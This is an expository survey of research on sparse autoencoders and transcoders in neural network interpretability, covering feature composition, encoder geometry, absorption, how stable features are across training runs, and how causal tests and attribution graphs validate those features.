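Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the sparsity penalty might make latents represent common combinations of features. Anders and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their inputs contained one feature from each of two pairs, and a toy network compressed the four features into two dimensions. When the two active features had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found even one of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs almost always learned combinations. They found the original features more often, but still not reliably, when three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature.

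Commenters on the post questioned whether this was a failure. With equal strengths, all the activations lie along the diagonals, so nothing in the SAE's training data distinguishes the features the experimenters had in mind. The lead author agreed that, for this dataset, the combinations were the actual features of the data. Researchers therefore need other evidence to claim that a network stores colour and shape separately, such as later layers that respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape.

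### How the encoder limits what an SAE can find

Even when a unique sparse code exists, an SAE's encoder may be too simple to compute it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each common encoder therefore works best when concepts are arranged in a particular way.

Hindupur and colleagues describe the encoder's nonlinear function as a projection, which replaces a list of scores with the closest list that satisfies some constraint. For the scores (2, −1, 0.5), ReLU gives (2, 0, 0.5), the closest list without negative numbers. TopK with k = 1 gives (2, 0, 0), the closest list that also has at most one nonzero entry. JumpReLU keeps scores above a learned threshold and sets the others to zero. They treat it as a combination of ReLU and a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which determines which latents are on.

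The constraint affects where in activation space a latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active where its score is among the k largest, and this region is a set of wedges. This suits concepts that lie in different directions from the origin. Because k is fixed, it also suits concepts that all need the same number of latents.

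Temperature illustrates the flat-boundary problem. Suppose cold, mild and hot lie in that order along a line. A ReLU latent can isolate cold or hot, but any latent active on mild is also active on cold or hot. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. Roughly, one ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the smallest convex region around its examples does not touch the smallest convex region around all other examples.

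Several latents together can isolate concepts that a single latent cannot. If one latent is active on everything warmer than cold and another on everything cooler than hot, both are active only on mild. A group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept this way if no other examples lie inside the convex region around it. "Extreme temperature" does not meet this condition, since mild lies between cold and hot. So an SAE may retain the information about a concept even when no single latent represents it.

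Hindupur and colleagues tested their predictions on four kinds of data. They scored latents with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a latent's activations that fall on examples of a concept with the share of that concept's examples that activate the latent.

The simplest data were clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had latents that scored perfectly on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but did not exceed 0.5 on one that no line could separate. TopK had middling scores on both clusters, although its best latent captured the separable one fairly well.

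Another dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. TopK autoencoders used the same number for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

The remaining tests used real activations. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, parts of speech varied in dimension, so TopK needed different values of k to represent them well. The ReLU and JumpReLU scores peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech. For DINOv2, a vision model, the same two encoders scored unevenly across ten image classes.

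Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, in which each latent responds to activations near a learned point. It scored perfectly on both test clusters in two dimensions, on the parts of speech, and on some image classes, including French horns and gas pumps. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, so its success on clusters partly results from its design. It also sometimes splits a concept into several parts, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that it is the best choice in general.

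The tests on real activations also rely on human categories. A latent that exactly matches the category "French horn" scores high whether or not the vision model computes with that category. These results are good evidence that the encoder affects which concepts researchers find, but weaker evidence that one encoder finds more of the variables the network computes with.

### Features that are curves or surfaces

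Some features, such as the circle of weekdays, seem to need more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied curves and surfaces of this kind, called manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

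Their theory replaces the weighted sum of directions with a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface. An SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct all of it. For example, two latents could capture a circle by giving each point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, if both are positive everywhere on the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, an idealised sparse decoder will do this for a shape that spans k dimensions. Some k dictionary directions must span the same space as the shape, the reconstruction error must be small, and the cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions must be below 1/(2k − 1). Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A flat circle spans two dimensions, so its limit is 1/3. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained encoder will find the code.

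An SAE can also divide up the shape. It might have a separate latent for each day, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, or cover the circle with many overlapping latents, which they call dilution. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs shattered the shapes when k was too low, diluted them when k was too high, and captured them best in between.

In Llama, none of the five types of SAE captured the shapes compactly. Rebuilding a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. With calendar years, for example, some latents were active for years that shared a last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The SAEs preserved most of the geometry, but it was hard to see from any single latent.

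Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose studying groups of latents. They grouped latents by how strongly one latent's activity predicted another's after accounting for the rest. This recovered known shapes, such as those for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Grouping latents by how similar their directions were worked less well. If the network's variable is a curve, the individual latents along it can accurately describe parts of it without being variables themselves.

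### Absorption and the wrong level of sparsity

The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to combine features that form a hierarchy. Every word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", so the child feature "ab" never occurs without its parent "a". An SAE can use one fewer active latent on "ab" words by adding the parent's direction to the child's latent. The "a" latent then doesn't activate on those words, although a researcher would expect it to. Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption.

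If p and c are the directions of the parent and child, and s and t are their strengths, then

s p + t c = (s − t) p + t (c + p)

Both sides are the same activation. On the right, the child's latent has the direction c + p, and the parent's latent has the value s − t. If the two strengths are equal, that value is zero and absorption is complete. A latent's value cannot be negative, so this exact alternative is impossible if the child is ever stronger than the parent in the data.

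Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found an example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, where they trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to 96% of the "ab" examples and 88% of the "ap" examples. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent that best matched "a" responded to only 24% and 34%. A separate "ab" latent had appeared, and its direction contained a substantial part of the "a" direction.

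The level of sparsity seems to explain much of this. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest one, the "a" latent was no longer lost. They also cite Chanin and colleagues, who found that choosing the wrong number of active latents made the learned directions correlated. Researchers could therefore check the sparsity by adjusting it until the directions overlap less. But related features might overlap in the network too, so researchers would be assuming something about the geometry they are trying to find.

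### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that these problems do not rule out a single correct dictionary. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set of M "atomic" features. It also requires that the feature directions satisfy a stronger version of the independence condition, and that every combination of K features occur with sufficiently varied strengths.

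Under these assumptions, no comparable dictionary can rebuild all the activations with fewer than K features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K features on some inputs, and one with the same M and K must be the atomic dictionary. The nine colour-shape latents are consistent with this theorem because the data lack the variety it requires, since no input has two colours.

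Nobody can check the theorem directly, since the atomic features are unknown and a real SAE may have too few latents for all of them. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a "recovery principle" for SAEs that are too small. If the SAE uses the right level of sparsity and comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction, it approximately recovers every atomic feature i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

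Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, m is the number of latents, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of pᵢ over all features except the m most common. The proof requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A separate theorem for hierarchies guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs but may not have the right directions. The guarantees are weak, because if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed grows only with the square root of the number of latents, although many more were recovered in simulations.

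The theory predicts that common features persist in larger SAEs, that SAEs trained on different texts share the features common in both sets of texts, and that parent features lost in medium-sized SAEs return in large ones. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models.

About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% had a match in an SAE trained on different texts, while directions found by principal component analysis matched in at most 15% of cases. On average, SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered both parents and children best. The "a" latent reappeared in the SAE with 131,072 latents, where it responded to at least 93% of the examples for each of the four prefixes examined.

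The definition of a match was fairly loose, requiring a cosine similarity of only 0.7. "Blue" and "blue square" have a similarity of 0.71 in the example above, so a combination could count as a match for one of its parts. A stricter rule accepts a pair only if neither direction has another possible match. It would reject "blue", which resembles three combinations. Under this rule, the overlap between SAEs trained on different texts fell only slightly, to between 25% and 57%.

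Persistence is still indirect evidence for atomic features. SAEs with the same objective may repeatedly find the same frequent combinations, and the theory predicts such "molecules" when the dictionary is too small or the sparsity too strict. Peng and colleagues also used the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they analysed the smaller ones, so that analysis cannot show that those latents are indivisible. They have not yet tested the predictions on the residual stream of a language model, which is the subject of most of the dispute about SAE features.

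The theory also allows a different interpretation of curves and surfaces. Peng and colleagues show that a few one-dimensional features can produce these shapes if the features' strengths vary together, and they reproduced the shapes for dates and colours with small sets of latents. Bhalla and colleagues would treat the whole shape as the unit, while Peng and colleagues would treat it as a pattern among smaller units. Both descriptions can reconstruct the same activations, so accurate reconstruction isn't evidence for one over the other.

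## Whether different sparse autoencoders find the same features

If a layer has one correct list of features, SAEs with different sizes or random starting values should find features from that same list. Leask and colleagues call the features on such a list canonical units. A set of canonical units is unique (there is no other such set), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). An SAE's dictionary can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a network stores three colours and three shapes separately, a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations covers all the data but is not atomic, because each latent divides into a colour and a shape.

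### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

A larger SAE usually has latents that a smaller one lacks, but the smaller one is not necessarily incomplete, because some of the extra latents may only be pieces of a broader latent it already has. Bricken and colleagues found that a smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE had separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII text. Templeton and colleagues, however, found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all.

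Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell these cases apart. They used eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of its latents' contributions, so a researcher can insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one by adding its contribution to the sum. If the error falls, the latent supplied information the smaller SAE lacked, but if the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. Suppose the activation is (3, 2) and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0). Adding a latent that contributes (0, 2) removes the error, while adding one that contributes (3, 0) gives (6, 0) and increases the error.

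To turn a smaller SAE into a larger one, they proceeded as follows:

1. They compared the direction of each latent in the larger SAE with every direction in the smaller one. If no cosine similarity reached 0.7, they called the latent novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent.
2. They added the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time.
3. They linked each reconstruction latent to the latents it resembled in the smaller SAE, and swapped each linked group as a whole.

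The cut-off of 0.7 is a shortcut, because testing every combination of latents would take too long. Results from the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents give it some support. Latents below the cut-off tended to lower the error when added alone, while those above it tended to raise it.

Leask and colleagues moved from a sparse autoencoder with 768 latents to one with 12,288 in four rounds, doubling the size each time. Adding latents and swapping them both improved reconstruction on average. Swapping also tended to reduce the number of active latents, so reconstruction latents seem to represent much the same information more sparsely.

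The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", but the most similar latents in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent is active, error rises by 0.29 in the larger SAE and by 0.59 in the smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, and they showed a similar pattern on average.

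A larger dictionary might still be complete. The error was still falling at the largest sizes tested, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the study did not include the very large SAEs that others have trained. Stitching measures completeness by reconstruction, so it can show that a dictionary lacks some information, but not that the added latent is the right unit for representing that information.

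### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". This would be expected if the sparsity penalty favours combined latents. To test whether latents in a large dictionary can be broken down into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. They trained a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents for each direction and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

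The meta-latents are often easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein divides into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby divides into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R. In a test on 1,000 latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of each latent's meta-latents to choose the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

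A direction in a large dictionary is therefore often roughly a sum of a few directions from a small one. The network may or may not use those few directions separately. It could write "scientist", "German" and "famous" separately, and later layers could read them separately. The "Einstein" latent would then merge features that the network keeps apart. Alternatively, the network could store Einstein as a single item and place it close to items that it treats similarly. The directions for Einstein and other scientists would then share a component even if no later layer used that component by itself. A meta-SAE would find the same split in both cases, because it learns only from the directions, not from what the network does with them.

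Some of the splits look more like associations in text than steps in a computation. For example, the latent for the Android operating system divides into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-latents also leave some variance unexplained, which may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If removing the "German" component from activations about Einstein left the model unable to give his nationality but still able to give his profession, and the same worked for other Germans, that would be good evidence that the network composes the Einstein direction from these parts.

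### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries of different sizes cannot match exactly, so a stricter test of uniqueness keeps the size fixed and changes only the random starting values. Paulo and Belrose compared such SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran the matching separately on encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

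By this rule, the two Pythia 160M SAEs in their Supreme Court example shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs they trained. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had descriptions that predicted their activity well.

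These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, fewer active latents and longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported overlaps above 90%, but *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that ordinary TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M with three different seeds shared less than 2% of their latents.

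One possible reading of the disagreement is that the latents are products of the dictionary rather than of the network, and that each training run finds one of many useful ways to divide up the network's activations. Paulo and Belrose lean toward this view. *PhysSAE* (2026) adopts it for networks that solve differential equations, reporting an average similarity of about 0.35 between seeds and describing the dictionaries as different but equally valid. But dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well can still differ in how accurately they describe the network.

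The network may instead have a definite set of features that SAEs find imperfectly. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between training runs to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. If some of these optima are much better than others, better training could make the runs agree more.

### More data and longer training

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, set out conditions under which more data would remove the disagreement. They prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it approach the same latents as the data grow, provided that:

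- both use the same objective;
- the loss on the sampled data approaches the true average loss;
- training comes close to the best possible solution;
- all the best solutions have the same latents, apart from their order.

If different sparse autoencoders continue to find different features, the data are inadequate, the training falls short, or the objective does not determine a unique dictionary. The last possibility would support the view that latents belong to the particular dictionary rather than to the network. If only the data or the training is inadequate, the network may still contain features that sparse autoencoders could find.

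Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of training data by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. They measured the share of latents in common using Paulo and Belrose's rule. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, this share rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9% for BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents across a batch of activations rather than in each activation. For ReLU SAEs it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAE while many of the latents still differed.

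*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports the same order of events in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Researchers who stop training when reconstruction levels off will therefore find more disagreement between dictionaries than they would if they trained longer.

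Longer training does not seem to remove the disagreement entirely. In the arithmetic transformer, the average similarity between each latent and its closest counterpart levelled off at 0.73. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The figures from Ghosh and colleagues may overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random values.

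### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

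The unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often, in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

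The unstable latents from different runs share a region with fewer dimensions than the one the stable latents occupy. The main dimensions found in one run described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main dimensions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example to show how SAE training runs could agree on a region but choose different axes within it. The example has 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Of these, 80 features have directions spread across the whole space, and the other 20 lie in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the region better than chance.

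The subspace result partly supports both readings. It explains how dictionaries can disagree about individual latents while reconstructing activations about equally well. If the network treats every direction in a region alike, as it may in a plane that contains a circle, then no set of axes is the correct one, and the choice of axes comes from the dictionary rather than the network.

But in the artificial example, there were definite features, and the SAEs failed to find them. The researchers partly recovered the true directions from the activations by collecting inputs on which only one unstable latent was active and clustering what the other latents left unexplained. Instability therefore doesn't rule out a real set of features that standard SAEs cannot isolate.

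The result for GPT-2 is also less specific than the plane in the example. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spanned about 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of directions, so two subspaces of this size overlap substantially by chance. The researchers also accept that some latents may be unstable for other reasons.

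### Removing matched latents

Two latents with similar decoder directions can still differ, because they can activate on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares the effects of removing latents. The experiments used the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the results may not hold for language models.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and matched them with latents in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution at the chosen layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output. Li then did the same with the matched latent and calculated

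error = ‖second change − first change‖² ÷ ‖first change‖²

with both squared lengths summed over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. If removing a latent changes the output by (4, 0) and removing its match changes it by (3, 1), the error is 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125, and the pair passes.

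At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second SAE's decoder directions were random and fixed during training. Some latents therefore have effects that do not depend on a particular training run, though their share varies greatly with the model, the layer and the dictionary.

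A close match in direction was necessary in these settings but not sufficient. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this standard still failed. The SAEs for that layer were not very sparse, with 552 of their 6,144 latents active on an average token.

Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, which might work if that SAE held the same information along different axes. For latents without a close match, the combination passed in at most 11 cases per setting, out of between 544 and 2,048, probably because a fixed combination cannot reproduce the conditions under which a single latent becomes active. This does not contradict the subspace result, since Li used ReLU SAEs on vision models and Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used TopK SAEs on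 GPT-2. But two SAEs can share a subspace even when researchers cannot make the same removals with both.

### When agreement comes from the method

Agreement between runs with different seeds can also be misleading, because the runs usually share an architecture, objective and training data, so they may all merge the same features.

Researchers have traced some apparent agreement between SAEs to the training procedure. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed making dictionaries more stable by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the stability came from the starting values and that the constraint made runs less alike. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions in every run, taken from the centres of clusters in the activations. On DINOv2, its mismatch between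 runs was 0.068, compared with 0.243 for the archetypal SAE and 0.433 for an ordinary SAE with random starting values. The order was the same for Pythia 160M.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for language models, that every SAE in it began from the same random seed. They suspect that this explains why other researchers had succeeded in matching latents between its layers. Another common procedure, resetting latents that have stopped activating, can also raise agreement between SAEs temporarily. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, similarity rose to 0.888 with resetting, then fell below the level reached without it.

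Changing the objective can raise agreement more permanently, but it is not always clear what the change achieves. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 live in one SAE. They suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalised SAEs with unpenalised ones of that size.

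Some evidence suggests that the surviving latents are also more useful. Steering with them changed the text in the expected way 13.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% before. But this comparison includes only latents with valid descriptions, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid description.

An SAE with more stable latents can also be less accurate. Among the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, a ReLU SAE had only 0.3% unstable latents but explained 83.3% of the variance in the layer's activations. A TopK SAE with nearly the same number of active latents had 9.8% unstable latents and explained 89.2% of the variance.

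Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents collapsed. The level of agreement they found therefore depends on something the network has learned, not only on the training method. This control rules out a bias that would produce the same latents from any activations. But the method could still have a bias that acts on what the network has learned, for instance by merging features that often occur together. Changing the seed would not reveal such a bias because every run would have it.

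## Whether sparse features do causal work in the network

SAEs from different training runs could all learn the same feature even if the network never uses it, because their training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do with an activation.

### Variance that later layers ignore

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, p and q. On each input, p is 10 or −10 and q is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The next layer computes y = 3q. An SAE with only two latents reconstructs the activation best by using one for each value of p. It then explains 100/101 of the variance, about 99%, but loses q, the only number that affects the output. Two latents for q would explain only about 1% of the variance but preserve the output exactly.

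Removing the latents for p would leave the output unchanged, but they might still look like good features. They would reappear in every training run, and they would have clear descriptions if p tracked something people recognise, such as the language of a text. Real SAEs have thousands of latents, and the choice between directions is rarely so stark. But representing a high-variance direction still improves the objective more than representing a low-variance one, whatever later layers do with either.

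### What steering and ablation establish

Researchers can rule out a case like p by intervening. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. Steering with latents, including some for deception and power-seeking, changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the latents' descriptions, so these directions affect the output. But Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features capture the model's computations.

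In the "blue square" example, removing the SAE latent doesn't show whether the network uses the combination or its parts. The network stores the colour and the shape separately, each with strength 1, and the SAE has one latent for the combination. If the output is 2 × blue + 3 × square, the network handles colour and shape separately, and removing the latent lowers the output from 5 to 0. Removing it has the same effect if the output is 5 × ReLU(blue + square − 1), although this network responds only to the combination. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by removing blue and square one at a time. In the first network the output falls by 2 and by 3, and in the second it falls by 5 both times. But researchers can run this test only if they have already thought of the smaller parts.

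Steering is even less selective. If later layers read the activation along a direction r, adding s times a direction v changes the reading by s(v · r). Any v that is not perpendicular to r therefore has some effect, which a large enough s makes visible. The usual indirect evaluations of latents can also be easy to pass. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

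### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ only approximates a language model's activations h, so h = ĥ + e, where e is the error. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% in e. The example with p and q shows that this percentage is a poor measure of how much of the network's behaviour is missing. Researchers therefore replace h with ĥ, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

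We can interpret the loss by finding the point in the model's original training at which it predicted equally badly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents made the model no better than it had been after 10% of its training compute. The part of the layer's output that the SAE fails to reconstruct clearly matters to later layers.

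The remainder's contents are harder to identify. It may contain rare features that the dictionary has no room for, low-variance directions like q, or structure that the encoder cannot isolate. Adding e back restores the behaviour exactly, but e itself remains unexplained.

### From activations to computation

A transcoder addresses the problem that SAEs describe activations without describing how the network computes them. If x is the input to an MLP block and y is its output, the two methods differ in one letter:

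SAE: ŷ = D S(Ey)

transcoder: ŷ = D S(Ex)

E and D are again the encoder and decoder, and S is a function such as TopK. The SAE reconstructs the block's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicts it from the block's input and can therefore replace the whole block. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small computes whether one number is greater than another. With SAEs, the effect of one latent on another in a later layer passes through neurons whose response varies with the input. Transcoders replace those neurons, which makes the effect much easier to trace.

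The substitution usually reduces accuracy. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) attribute some of this loss to transcoders' use of single directions as parts. With only K latents active, the output on any input must lie in a K-dimensional subspace, whereas the original block has no such limit. They replaced the directions with linear transformations and again allowed only a few to be active at a time. On language models with up to 3 billion parameters, their method lost less accuracy than transcoders at the same sparsity and did about as well on tests of how specialised and steerable the parts were. A decomposition's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the researcher builds it from directions or transformations.

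Olah (2025) also warns, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, that a transcoder can have clear latents and predict the outputs accurately on its training data while computing them differently from the network. By contrast, an SAE with awkward latents may make activations hard to understand, but it does not mislead anyone about what the activations contain.

### A replacement that memorises

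Olah's example, which he presents as preliminary, is a network that takes the absolute value of each entry in a list. Two neurons per entry are enough:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each input entry was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learned latents that matched these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the data a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra latent that activated on p and produced the answer for it, although the network had no special mechanism for p.

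A simplified version shows why this happens. Suppose the extra latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. On p the result is 1, so one active latent replaces three and the sparsity penalty falls. The latents for the separate entries must now be zero on p. The latent for x₁ can do this by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which still equals ReLU(x₁) whenever x₂ and x₃ are 0. If few training inputs have more than one nonzero entry among the first three, the replacement is nearly always right. But on (1, 1, 0, 0, …) it returns all zeros, while the network returns (1, 1, 0, 0, …).

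The network and the replacement give the same output on p, but their outputs respond differently to small changes in the input. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 lowers only y₁ in the network, but lowers y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the replacement. The Jacobian is the table of all such responses at a given input. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, the memorised latent disappeared, though some of the other latents stayed slightly distorted.

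The remedy has limits. A transcoder can reduce the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. If a network stores features in superposition, an exact match may not be desirable, because neurons that represent one feature also respond slightly to others. Still, the Jacobian is a property of the network, and matching it selects a different mechanism from the one that a researcher's preference for sparsity selected, although both have the same output on p.

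### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP block in a language model at once with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

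That is too inaccurate to explain the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate, corrected replacement for each prompt they study. They draw its computation as an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. They hold both fixed at the recorded values. The direct effect of one latent on another is then proportional to the first latent's activity.
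3. They add each transcoder's error back in, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly.
4. They draw a node for each active latent, input token, error term and likely output. The edge from one node to another is the first node's activity times the weight between them. If two latents with activities 2 and 3 feed a third with weights 0.5 and −0.2, the edges are 1 and −0.6, and the third receives 0.4.
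5. They remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.
6. They group latents with similar roles by hand.

Evidence that the graph is right has to come from interventions on the original model. The exact match in the third step doesn't provide it, because the error terms guarantee a match whether or not the graph is right.

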